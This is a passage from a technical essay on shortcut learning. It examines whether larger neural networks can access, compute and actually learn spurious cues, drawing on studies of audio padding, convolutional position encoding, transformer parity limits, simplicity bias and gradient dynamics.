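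The same thing can happen with a very simple cue. Suppose the input is two random bits, the cue is whether they differ, and the label again matches the cue 85% of the time. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability, can obtain all 0.39 bits of information if it is given the cue directly, but none if it is given only the two original bits. Neither bit helps predict the label on its own, and no weighted sum can express whether the two differ, so the best it can do is give every example a probability of 50%. Adding one small hidden layer lets the model compute the cue from the original bits.

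The version given the original bits has more weights than the version given the cue, but it can't represent the same rule. So having more weights doesn't guarantee that step 1 of the proof holds.

*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that computing a feature creates no information in Shannon's sense and only makes existing information more usable. How usable that information was to begin with depends on the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a broader theory on this idea. One example it uses is a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output looks random to any observer who has realistic computing power but lacks the secret starting value. If that value determined the labels, a tiny model given the value could predict them perfectly, while a huge model given only the generator's output could do no better than guess.

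Müller and colleagues used an audio library to find where the speech began and gave the silence network only the resulting number of seconds. The network's success shows how much that number reveals about the label, but not that a detector can get the number from the sound, because the library had already measured it.

This gap in the argument is small for silence, because finding the length of an opening silence takes little more than checking when the loudness first passes a threshold. Elabid and Arar also predicted the length from every layer of WavLM, which is direct evidence that at least one large model retains most of this information. The gap is wider if researchers labelled the cue by hand or obtained it from another large model, because measuring the cue may then be harder than the original task.

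### The best setting and the trained one

The proof shows that a good setting exists, but training may not find it. A trained model's error equals the lowest error that any of its settings can achieve, plus some excess. Containing the smaller model ensures only that the larger model's lowest achievable error is no higher, so the larger model can still have a higher error after training.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) gives a well-known example of a larger network doing worse than a smaller one. The researchers trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers to classify photographs. The deeper network could in principle match the shallower one by copying its layers and using the extra ones to pass the result on unchanged. But its error on validation images was 28.54%, against 27.94% for the shallower network. Training had failed to find settings that worked as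 well as the copy would have. Memorisation wasn't the cause, because the deeper network's error was also higher on the training images. The researchers then added connections that carry a signal past each pair of layers, which makes it much easier for a layer to leave its input unchanged. With these connections, the deeper network's error fell to 25.03%, against 27.88% for the shallower one.

A larger family of functions can also do worse because the training data are limited. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes a network trained on images with random labels. It fitted the training data perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. A family that large contains many functions that fit the training examples equally well, and some of them are useless on new data. Even when the family is guaranteed to contain a function with low error on new data, training may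 return a different one.

Traditional theory expresses this risk as a bound on the gap between training error and test error, which grows with the number of weights relative to the number of training examples. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for V-information: estimates from a fixed amount of data become less certain as the family becomes more complex. In practice, though, larger networks often generalise better than smaller ones. The traditional bound is uninformative for most of them, because once a network has more weights than training examples, it only limits the gap to 100%. The theory is therefore a reason not to assume that a larger model will match the small one, but it doesn't justify expecting the larger model to do worse.

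Further training can move a model away from a good setting it has already reached. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. After ten passes through the training data, all four models obtained less usable information from the test set than they had earlier, though their accuracy had fallen only slightly. Their families hadn't changed, so the best achievable result was the same throughout.

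Each guarantee also applies only to the distribution the test cases came from. The silence network did much better on the evaluation set than on the development set, so the two sets give different bounds for the same family of detectors. The bound is useless on In-the-Wild, where Elabid and Arar's cue-only model did no better than guessing.

### Accuracy and use

Even if training does find a setting that beats the small model, that setting may not use the cue. Suppose the worked example also had a core feature, such as a flaw in the synthetic voice, that points to the right label 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the cue. A detector that uses only this feature is 90% accurate, so it meets the 81% guarantee without using silence at all.

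A detector that makes the best possible use of both the core feature and the cue is no more accurate than one that uses the core feature alone. When the two disagree, the odds favour the core feature by about 1.6 to 1, so the best decision is always to follow it.

The cue does change how confident the detector should be. When the features agree, the chosen label is right about 98% of the time, and when they disagree, only about 61% of the time. Networks usually train on a penalty like the one in V-information, which rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct labels, so the network has a reason to use the cue even though doing so wouldn't improve its accuracy.

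Measuring the cue's information on its own therefore overstates what it adds. In this example, the cue carries 0.39 bits alone but only about 0.15 bits beyond the core feature, because the two often carry the same information. Ethayarajh and colleagues made a similar comparison using BERT, a pretrained language model, and online posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text gave BERT 0.724 bits about the label, and a list of 50 potentially offensive words gave it 0.490 bits. To see whether the words merely reflected a post's sentiment, they measured what the words added once BERT already had the sentiment. The words still added 0.482 bits, so nearly all of their information about the label was separate from sentiment.

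That comparison still describes what a family of models can get from the data, not how a particular trained model uses the words. Overall accuracy doesn't show this either. If a model is right 90% of the time and the cue is right 85% of the time, the model's mistakes could all be in cases where the cue is wrong, so that it gets only a third of those cases right, or they could all be in cases where the cue is right.

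## When can a larger model not see or compute the cue?

The capacity claim fails if the cue never reaches the larger model, or if no setting of its weights can compute the cue. Researchers have made mistakes both by assuming access without checking and by declaring a cue inaccessible when it wasn't.

### Cues that never reach the model

In the fake-news collection with a subject field, real articles carry one of two subjects and fake articles carry one of six others, so the field alone gave a perfect score in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* A detector of any size can't use the field if it receives only the title and body.

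The text also reveals much the same information. The real articles all came from one news agency, Reuters, and the fakes came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so an article's source determines both its possible subjects and its house style. The audit removed the subject field, duplicate articles and the agency's name, which appeared in 99% of real articles and almost no fakes. A linear classifier still had an F1 of 0.9814 on what remained, compared with 0.9935 before the agency's name and the duplicates were removed. (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fakes that the classifier flags, and its maximum is 1.) Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words lowered F1 only to 0.926. The word "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to agency copy, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to web pages.

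Some developers remove cues on purpose. Models that classify encrypted internet traffic often work on the raw bytes of each packet, and the packet's header can identify a particular machine or recording session. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists what different models discard. ET-BERT never receives the headers that contain internet addresses, so a cue-only model's success on addresses is not evidence that ET-BERT could use them. Two others, netFound and TrafficFormer, also delete or randomise fields such as timestamps. These models could all train on the same captured traffic and still have different cues available.

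Routine preprocessing can have the same effect by accident, and it is hard to guess which cues will survive:

- **Cropping** removes whatever falls outside the crop. Random crops of speech often lose the opening silence, but Elabid and Arar kept the central 4 seconds of each recording, which hardly affected it. The median opening silence inside the crop was still 0.72 seconds for real recordings and 0.04 for fakes. Many of the recordings were shorter than 4 seconds to begin with.
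- **Resizing** every picture to the same dimensions discards the original dimensions. If one class came from smaller originals, though, its enlarged pictures will tend to be blurrier, and blur can stand in for size.
- **Normalisation** of a recording to a fixed peak volume hides how loud it was but preserves the ratio of speech to background noise.
- **Tokenisation** splits text into the units that a model receives, and the clean-up before it may discard capitals, digits or punctuation.

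In the fake-news audit, the smaller and larger models each received some text that the other did not. The linear classifiers received only letters and apostrophes, while DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million weights, also received punctuation and digits. But in the main experiment DistilBERT got at most 256 tokens of each article, and the average article had 415 words, so it could not use cues at the ends of long articles, which the linear classifiers could.

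### Cues that preprocessing adds

Software usually feeds recordings to a model in batches. The recordings in a batch must have the same length, so the software pads the shorter ones with zeros. An *attention mask* is supposed to make the padding harmless by excluding it from the model's later calculations.

In WavLM Base, padding changes the representation of the speech before the mask has any effect, because the first layer rescales each of its 512 channels by the channel's mean and variance over the whole input, including the padded zeros. Elabid and Arar measured the change on 500 training files padded to 4 seconds. Without the mask, padding altered the features at layer 4 by 31% of their average size on full recordings and 44% on recordings with the silence trimmed. With the mask, it still altered them by 15% and 34%.

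The change grows with the amount of padding. On trimmed audio without a mask, the change was about 20% for files with less than one second of padding and 94% for files with more than three seconds. This could undermine an experiment that removes silence, because trimming shortens real recordings more than fakes. The software then pads the trimmed files back to a fixed length, so the amount of padding becomes a new cue that partly reflects the removed silence.

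The danger was small in this dataset. A classifier given only the amount of padding had EERs of 41.6% to 48.9%, not far from guessing. Padding also made little difference to the detectors' error rates on the evaluation set. One classifier trained on full audio had an error rate of 1.23% with padding and 1.48% without, and one trained on trimmed audio had 6.42% with padding and 6.44% without. Elabid and Arar still extracted all their features without padding, so that each recording's representation would depend only on its own samples.

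### Position in convolutional networks

A model's design may prevent it from using a cue that is in the input. The standard example is position in a picture. Geirhos and colleagues ruled out the position shortcut for convolutional networks in their example of stars and moons, because these networks apply the same filters everywhere in the picture. Many of these networks also apply *global pooling*, which keeps only the average or strongest response of each filter and discards where it occurred.

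Ordinary convolutional networks can use position because they process pixels near the edges of a picture differently from those in the middle. As a filter five pixels wide slides along a row, it applies all five of its weights in turn to a pixel in the middle. It applies only one weight to the outermost pixel if it has to stay inside the picture, and three if the picture has a border of zeros just wide enough to keep the output the same size. A filter can therefore respond to a shape everywhere except near one edge, and pooling preserves the fact that it responded.

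Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that a network with one layer and a single 5×5 filter could perfectly distinguish a patch in the top left corner from an identical patch in the bottom right. They then built a dataset with a position shortcut. The task was to say whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one, and in the training pictures one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. They trained a four-layer network with each of four ways of handling the border, none of which adds weights, and tested it with the positions as in training and then swapped.

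| Border | Accuracy, same positions | Accuracy, swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Picture wraps around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zeros, wide enough for every weight to meet every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The first two networks relied almost entirely on position, while the last two could not use it and had to learn the order of the colours. A cue-only model given the height of the blocks would score perfectly on the training distribution whichever border the larger network had, so its score doesn't show whether the larger network could use position.

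Edge effects also reach far into a picture, because each added layer widens the area that influences a response. An 18-layer network could still tell the two positions apart when Kayhan and van Gemert added a border 128 pixels wide. That is wider than the distance from any pixel to the nearest edge in a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, which is at most 112 pixels.

Later claims about what convolutional networks can't do have needed the same scrutiny. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) write in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that "a lack of padding precludes position encoding", yet the network in the table that relied most completely on position had no padding. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains that position information can also survive global pooling, because it is encoded in which channels respond.

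### Counting and parity in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, move information between positions in a text by *attention*. Each attention head computes a weighted average over the positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes the result. This design makes some simple-looking cues difficult to compute.

A cue-only model might receive the number of times a word appears in a document, already counted by a script, but a transformer reading the document would have to count for itself. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single layer can count any token exactly if token vectors have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens. Each token then gets its own coordinate, and averaging over the text gives a histogram. Most language models have far more tokens than coordinates, so the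 vectors overlap and the counts interfere with one another. A single layer can still count a token by attending only to its copies, but its feed-forward network must then grow in proportion to the length of the text.

This is less of an obstacle to shortcuts than it looks, because the theorems concern exact counts of whichever token the question names. A shortcut usually depends only on whether one fixed word's frequency passes a rough threshold, and a single coordinate is enough to track that word's share of the text.

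Parity is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. It is a less likely shortcut but a cleaner test of whether a larger model contains a smaller one. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (Peri, Febbe and Fanelli, 2026) proves that a feed-forward network with one hidden layer of *N* units can compute the parity of *N* bits. Every hidden unit receives the sum of the inputs, which has only *N* + 1 possible values. Each unit switches on at a different point between those values, so the output can alternate between positive for an even number of 1s and negative for an odd number. For 11 bits, the network needs 144 weights.

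*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one layer of attention with *k* heads can compute the parity of *k* bits but not of *k* + 1, even with unlimited dimension and numerical precision. An attention layer with ten heads and a million weights therefore can't compute the parity of 11 bits, which a feed-forward network can compute with 144 weights.

That limit applies to attention on its own. If inputs have a fixed length, one head can average the bits and a feed-forward network after it can compute the parity from that average. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute parity for inputs of every length. The proof uses *average sensitivity*, the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer, averaged over all inputs. For the parity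 of *n* bits this is *n*, because changing any bit changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer it grows little faster than √*n*, so the transformer must fail once inputs are long enough.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every input length. Earlier proofs that no fixed number of layers would suffice had assumed "hard" attention, in which each head attends to exactly one position, whereas real transformers take weighted averages. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) note that parity becomes impossible again if numerical precision is fixed instead of growing with the length of the input. They also note that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in theory carry out any computation.

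Altabaa and colleagues compared seven such theories with what small transformers actually learned. Three of the theories imply that a transformer can't tell whether a string has more 1s than 0s, but transformers trained on strings of up to 32 bits learned to do this and could still do it at 256 bits. Three theories classed parity as easy, but four-layer transformers scored only 49.7% to 59.1% on their own training examples, even when the strings were just 8 bits long. Only 256 such strings exist, so lack of data can't explain the failure. Altabaa and colleagues attribute it more to the training process than to any limit on what the network can represent.

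Size doesn't make up for such a difference in design. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) gave the same complete inputs to a feed-forward network and a GPT-like transformer with about 35 times as many weights. The smaller network learned parities over more bits.

### How to check access

The safest place to look for a cue is the *tensor*, the array of numbers that the larger model receives after cropping, resizing, padding and tokenisation. The simplest check is to change the cue in the original file, rerun the preprocessing and compare the two tensors. If they are identical, as they would be after a change to a news article's subject field, the model has no direct access to the cue. It may still receive something that accompanies the cue, such as a news agency's house style.

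If the tensors differ, the next step is to train a *probe*, a model that predicts the cue from the tensor. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the cue is present in a form that the probe can use (V-information with the probe's family as *V*), unless the probe is detecting the label instead. This can happen because the cue and the label are correlated in the dataset. For example, a probe for silence length might detect a synthetic voice and predict "short". Testing the probe separately on real and fake recordings would reveal this.

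Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, avoided the problem by training a probe to produce a map that brightened steadily from one side to the other, whatever the picture showed. The probe was a single convolutional layer that took the internal features of a frozen, pretrained ResNet as input. Its maps had a correlation of 0.933 with the correct one. The correlation was 0.987 for completely black pictures, so the probe can't have been relying on objects that tend to appear in certain places.

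The same probe applied directly to the original pictures had a correlation of only 0.012. Every pixel in a picture's tensor has a row and a column, but a small filter without padding cannot detect them. From this result alone, Islam and colleagues might have concluded that position was unavailable to the larger network. The probe's design also mattered for internal features. For those of another network, VGG, the correlation was 0.542 with a filter one pixel wide and 0.828 with a filter seven pixels wide.

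A more demanding check is to train the larger architecture to predict the cue from its usual input. Success shows that the architecture can both access and compute the cue, as Kayhan and van Gemert's corner test showed for position. Failure is still ambiguous, as the transformers that couldn't learn 8-bit parity show. Altabaa and colleagues found another example when they trained small transformers to predict whether a given link was present in a network of points. The transformers failed when trained only on the final answer, but could learn the task when training also included feedback on every link.

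If a probe fails to recover the cue, the cue may be absent, the probe may be too weak, or its training may have gone badly. If stronger probes and richer feedback also fail, absence becomes more plausible but is still not proven. Proving it requires either identical tensors or a theorem whose assumptions about depth, attention, precision and borders match the model.

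## Will training lead a larger network to the cue?

Even if a larger network receives the cue and some setting of its weights would use it, training can still end with a different rule. Nearly all neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the *loss*, which is the average penalty on the training data, and then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Stochastic* gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small random batch of examples at each step.

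The calculation covers only small changes from the current weights. A network therefore learns a feature quickly if measuring it slightly better immediately lowers the loss. Learning is slow when the feature helps only after many weights have changed together. Most suspected shortcuts help immediately, which is the main reason to expect the learning claim to hold.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to settle on simple rules. Many researchers saw it as an advantage because it could explain why huge networks don't just memorise their training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that it can also make a network ignore useful features completely.

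They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs in order to use it. The simplest feature in their artificial data was a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. For the complex features, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands along a line. In one dataset, a simple feature and 249 complex ones each determined the label perfectly, but trained networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all 249 complex features did not affect how well the networks separated the classes, while scrambling the simple feature reduced their performance to chance.

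The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs made no difference. The photographs were also useful, since a network trained on just them was 95.4% accurate. But the digit was the better predictor here, and the networks lost no accuracy on ordinary test data by ignoring the photographs.

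Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time while the complex seven-band features predicted it perfectly. Networks trained with the simple feature reached only 94% to 95% test accuracy, compared with 100% for networks trained without it, and scrambling the complex features didn't change the lower figure. Adding the simple feature therefore made the networks worse even on test data from the same source as the training data, and a search over training settings such as the step size didn't fix this.

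These datasets exaggerate the contrast between simple and complex features, and few real tasks separate the two so clearly. But they show that a network may still rely on a shortcut when a better core feature is available, even if it could learn that feature from the same number of examples were the shortcut absent.

### Predictivity and availability

Counting straight pieces works only for features built from them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann and colleagues, describes features more generally by two properties. *Predictivity* is how often a feature indicates the correct label. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label.

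To vary the two separately, the researchers generated artificial data in three steps:

1. Choose a label, 1 or −1, and draw two numbers that tend to have the same sign as the label. One is the shortcut feature and the other the core feature. The distance between the class averages sets each feature's predictivity.
2. Multiply each number by its own *amplification* and spread it over 100 inputs along a random direction. Greater amplification makes a feature more available.
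3. Add the two results together. Optionally, first pass a feature through several layers of a random network, which the researchers call *nesting*. More layers make the feature harder to recover.

An ideal classifier would also use the shortcut to some extent, since it carries information. The researchers therefore measured how much each model relied on the shortcut relative to the core feature, and subtracted the same measure for the ideal classifier. The difference is the model's *shortcut bias*, on a scale from −1 to 1. One trained network had a bias of 0.53.

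When each feature was 90% accurate, networks relied more on the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it than on the core feature, even when it was the worse predictor. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in networks without a nonlinear function between layers, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut had a similar effect to amplifying the shortcut.

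In the original argument, the small model's score measures only the cue's predictivity. The model receives the cue already extracted, so availability doesn't affect the score. Two cues that are each right 85% of the time give equally good cue-only models, even if a larger network would learn one immediately and the other hardly at all.

Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical account based on the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. In extremely wide networks, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so the result of training can be calculated. They prove that a network with one hidden layer has the bias if its units are ReLUs but not if they are linear.

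Suppose we apply their formula for the ReLU case to a core feature that is right 90% of the time and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time. The features' averages, in units of their standard deviations, are then 1.28 and 1.04. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut if the shortcut's amplification times its average exceeds the same product for the core feature. This happens once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's. The proof assumes very little variation within each class and replaces the kernel with an approximation, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact threshold.

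### A case worked through

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, trace training step by step in a case simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, called exclusive or (XOR), is the core feature. The third number is the cue, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, the *conflict cases*. The remaining numbers are random noise.

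If λ is 0.1, a cue-only model, which copies the third number, is right 90% of the time. It gets every ordinary example right and every conflict case wrong. XOR gets every example right, so a network that had already learned it could not improve its accuracy by using the cue.

Training nevertheless starts with the cue. The cue is the third number, which agrees with the label 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.8. The first and second numbers each have zero correlation with the label and help only in combination. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with small random starting weights. At first, the gradient on a unit's cue weight is proportional to ½ − λ, or 0.4. The gradient towards XOR depends on how often the first two numbers decide whether the unit switches on, and they rarely do while many noise inputs outweigh them. With 100 inputs, the formulas give a typical value of about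 0.04 for XOR, a tenth of the cue's. The ratio between the two grows with the square root of *d*.

The analysis divides training into three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each hidden unit, the weight on the cue takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that every unit pushes the answer towards the cue's label.
- **Phase Ib** is also short. The cue weights grow exponentially, and by the end the network's answer is almost always the cue's. The XOR weights grow too, but from a much weaker start.
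- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The cue weights keep growing, though more slowly, and they hold back the XOR weights.

The cue makes XOR harder for the network to learn in two ways. The loss gives little weight to examples that the network already classifies correctly with confidence, and those now include nearly all the examples on which the cue is right. A large weight on the cue can also determine by itself whether a unit switches on, so the first two numbers seldom affect whether it does.

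The main theorem describes the network after roughly as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the cue. As *d* grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the cue and label agree and to 0 where they conflict. The larger network therefore learns the same rule as the cue-only model, even though it has enough data to learn the true one.

The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so conflict cases must become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs, *d*, grows. A constant λ of 0.1 doesn't meet this condition, because 1/log *d* is only about 0.22 with 100 inputs and falls below 0.1 at about 22,000. But the analysis of Phases Ia and Ib covers a constant λ. In a simulation with λ = 0.1, 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, training went through all three phases, with large cue weights and suppressed XOR weights. A network that follows the cue completely at this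 λ would score 90% on ordinary test data and zero on the conflict cases.

We can roughly work out what happens later for the same λ. The cue weights stop growing when the network gives the cue's label a probability of 90%, which is how often the cue is right. The loss weights each example by the probability the network gives the wrong label, which is then 0.1 for ordinary examples and 0.9 for conflict cases. Ordinary examples make up 90% of the data, so their total pull is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Conflict cases make up the other 10%, so their total pull is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. These pulls cancel for the cue, which is right on ordinary examples and wrong on conflict cases. For XOR, which is right on both, they add up to 0.18, so its weights can keep growing.

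LaBonte and Muthukumar turn this into an estimate for a single idealised unit. Let γ be log((1 − λ)/λ), and let *w* be the size of the XOR weight when the cue weight has stopped growing. The XOR weight catches up after a time of

log(√γ / *w*) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ),

measured in steps multiplied by the step size. If *w* is 0.001, this is about 18 for λ = 0.1 and 84 for λ = 0.01. A cue that is right 99% of the time instead of 90% therefore delays the core feature by a factor of about four and a half.

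Simulations of whole networks support this picture. With a large enough constant λ, several units began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified conflict cases correctly too. The hidden units split into two groups, one for XOR and one for the cue, and the network never fully lost the cue. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because they have no proof for networks with many units. Their analysis also assumes a two-layer network that sees fresh examples at every step, with only one cue and one core feature. Still, it shows that the same network on the same data can follow the cue at one point in training and the core feature later, so a claim about which one it learns should specify when.

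### Why the cue can keep its influence

In practice, networks usually train many times on the same limited set of examples, so they can also deal with conflict cases by memorising them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a linear model in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. The model's 300 inputs were a core feature that was always right, a cue that was ten times larger but right only 90% of the time, and 298 of pure noise.

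After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the cue was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. It classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the cue was right and about 30% when it was wrong. It had fit the training examples where the cue was wrong by using patterns in the noise that happened to identify them. Training for 50,000 passes through the data didn't help, because the loss was already almost zero.

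Both features were equally simple, so simplicity can't explain this result. Puli and colleagues trace it to *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classification, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct label. The *margin* of an example is the model's output in favour of the correct label. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, minimising cross-entropy leads towards the smallest weights that give every example at least a certain margin. A large cue needs only a small weight to produce a large margin. The researchers prove that, with few enough conflict cases and enough noise inputs, using the cue and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the core feature.

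If the loss is part of the reason a model relies on the cue, changing the loss should reduce that reliance. Puli and colleagues tried several losses that discourage very large margins, so that a model gains little by being extremely confident on the examples where the cue works. They tested these losses on three common datasets: Waterbirds, where the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and the cue is the background; CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender; and CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the cue is the mention of particular groups of people. The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and cue.

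| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Cross-entropy, damped at large margins | 78.6% | 79.4% | 69.6% |
| Cross-entropy plus a penalty on large outputs | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |

Each figure is an average of only two training runs, and the CelebA result for ordinary cross-entropy varied a lot between them. Still, both alternatives did better on all three datasets without labels for the cue in the training data. Worst-group accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy on CelebA also varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the step size and the amount of *weight decay*, a form of regularisation that steadily shrinks the weights.

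How much a network relies on the cue also depends on the training pictures. Hermann and colleagues altered the pictures in Waterbirds without changing how well the background predicted the label. Networks relied more on the bird when it was enlarged, or when parts of the background were masked or noise was added to it. These changes also affected a network that had already trained on a large collection of photographs, though its earlier training seemed to reduce their effect. A cue-only model that received just the type of background, land or water, would score the same on every version.

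Large margins are only part of the explanation. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) again use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which can be broken down into patterns called *eigenfunctions*. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ (unrelated to the λ above), and in a very wide network the error along that pattern shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλ*t*), where η is the step size and *t* is time. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, by the time the network has removed 99% of the error along the first pattern, it has removed only 37% along the second.

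For linear networks, Lim and colleagues prove that features shared by large clusters of training examples have large eigenvalues. A common shortcut produces such clusters, so the network learns it early. The shortcut also ends training with a much larger weight than a rarer feature if the examples within each cluster vary enough. Suppose 90% of examples form one cluster and 10% form another, and the cluster averages are perpendicular with length 1. If the variance within clusters is 1, the final weights on the two directions are 0.9/1.9 and 0.1/1.1, a ratio of about five to one. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.9/0.91 and 0.1/0.11, which are nearly equal.

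These weights come from minimising squared error, which doesn't reward ever-larger margins. Lim and colleagues also show that with a strong enough penalty on large outputs, training with cross-entropy leads to the same decision boundary as training with squared error. Controlling margins can therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut without eliminating it, which fits the incomplete improvements in the table.

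This is compatible with the finding that linear networks have no shortcut bias, because the two papers measure different things. Hermann and colleagues subtract the best possible classifier's reliance on the cue from the network's, while Lim and colleagues calculate the weights of the best linear fit to the training data. A linear model can rely heavily on a cue simply because the cue works for most of the examples.

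Lim and colleagues also devised a way to measure a feature's availability in real data, by checking how closely the feature matches the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In a pretrained 18-layer ResNet, the shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA were more available than the true labels. However, the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which weakens this evidence. In a cleaner test, the cue was a patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits, and enlarging it from one pixel to seven by seven made it more available.

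### When another cue takes its place

Large datasets often contain several shortcuts, and a network may rely on one that nobody tested. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each determined the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed these properties in every combination to see which property each network followed.

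A feed-forward network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour. When the researchers scored the answers by colour, accuracy was close to 100%. When they scored them by scale, shape or orientation, the feed-forward network and the transformer were about 33% accurate, which is chance with three classes. The ResNet made some use of these three properties. The properties ranked in much the same order over ten runs with different starting weights.

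Four cue-only models, one for each property, would all have scored 100% on data like the training set. Someone who tested only orientation and concluded that the ResNet could learn to use it would have been right, since the ResNet did so when orientation alone determined the label. But they would have been wrong to predict that the ResNet would learn to use orientation from the original training data.

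Removing one shortcut from a dataset can lead a network to rely on another that it had hardly used before. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the set of cues, the networks relied mainly on scale. In photographs of faces where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, the networks relied most on ethnicity, and when the researchers left ethnicity out, the networks relied most on gender.

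In the face experiment, the networks classified ordinary test pictures almost perfectly, but none of the three properties fully accounted for their answers. The researchers suspect there was another cue they hadn't labelled. Showing that a network doesn't use a particular cue is therefore not evidence that it has learned the task, since it may be using another.

### Cues that training can't find

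Sometimes gradient descent can't find the cue at all. The standard example is the parity of a set of bits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, picked a random subset of *d* input bits, labelled each example by the parity of that subset, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10*d* ReLU units, more than enough to represent the parity of any subset. As *d* increased, the network learned less and less in a fixed number of steps. At around 30 bits, it did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

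The reason is that the gradient contains almost no information about which subset determines the label. For a network trained on squared error, the argument goes as follows:

1. The only part of the gradient that depends on the correct rule is the average, over all inputs, of the correct label times the network's sensitivity to its weights.
2. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated.
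3. For a set of uncorrelated rules, the squares of these averages can't add up to more than a fixed total, *G*², the average squared size of the sensitivity.
4. There are 2^*d* possible subsets, so the average rule's share is at most *G*²/2^*d*.

With 30 bits, that share is less than a billionth of *G*². The gradient is almost the same whichever subset produced the labels, and noise from sampling and rounding easily hides the difference. A wider or deeper network doesn't help, because the argument applies to any architecture. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a family of models in which parity can remain hard to learn even though bad local minima don't obstruct learning.

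The theorem applies only to parity over a random, unknown subset of the bits. Researchers have solved the parity of all the bits with a suitable recurrent network. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that nearly uninformative gradients don't prove that SGD can never learn parity. The right algorithm can reconstruct the rule from the gradients on individual random inputs.

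Parities of fewer bits are easier to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture, proved under certain assumptions, that a standard network needs on the order of *d*^(*k* − 1) steps to learn the parity of *k* bits out of *d*. With 100 inputs, this grows from about 100 steps for two bits to 10,000 for three and 100 million for five. XOR is the two-bit case, which is why the network in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis can learn it at all. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work in which gradient descent gradually strengthens the relevant inputs during a long plateau in performance. So a network that shows no sign of using such a cue may only need more training.

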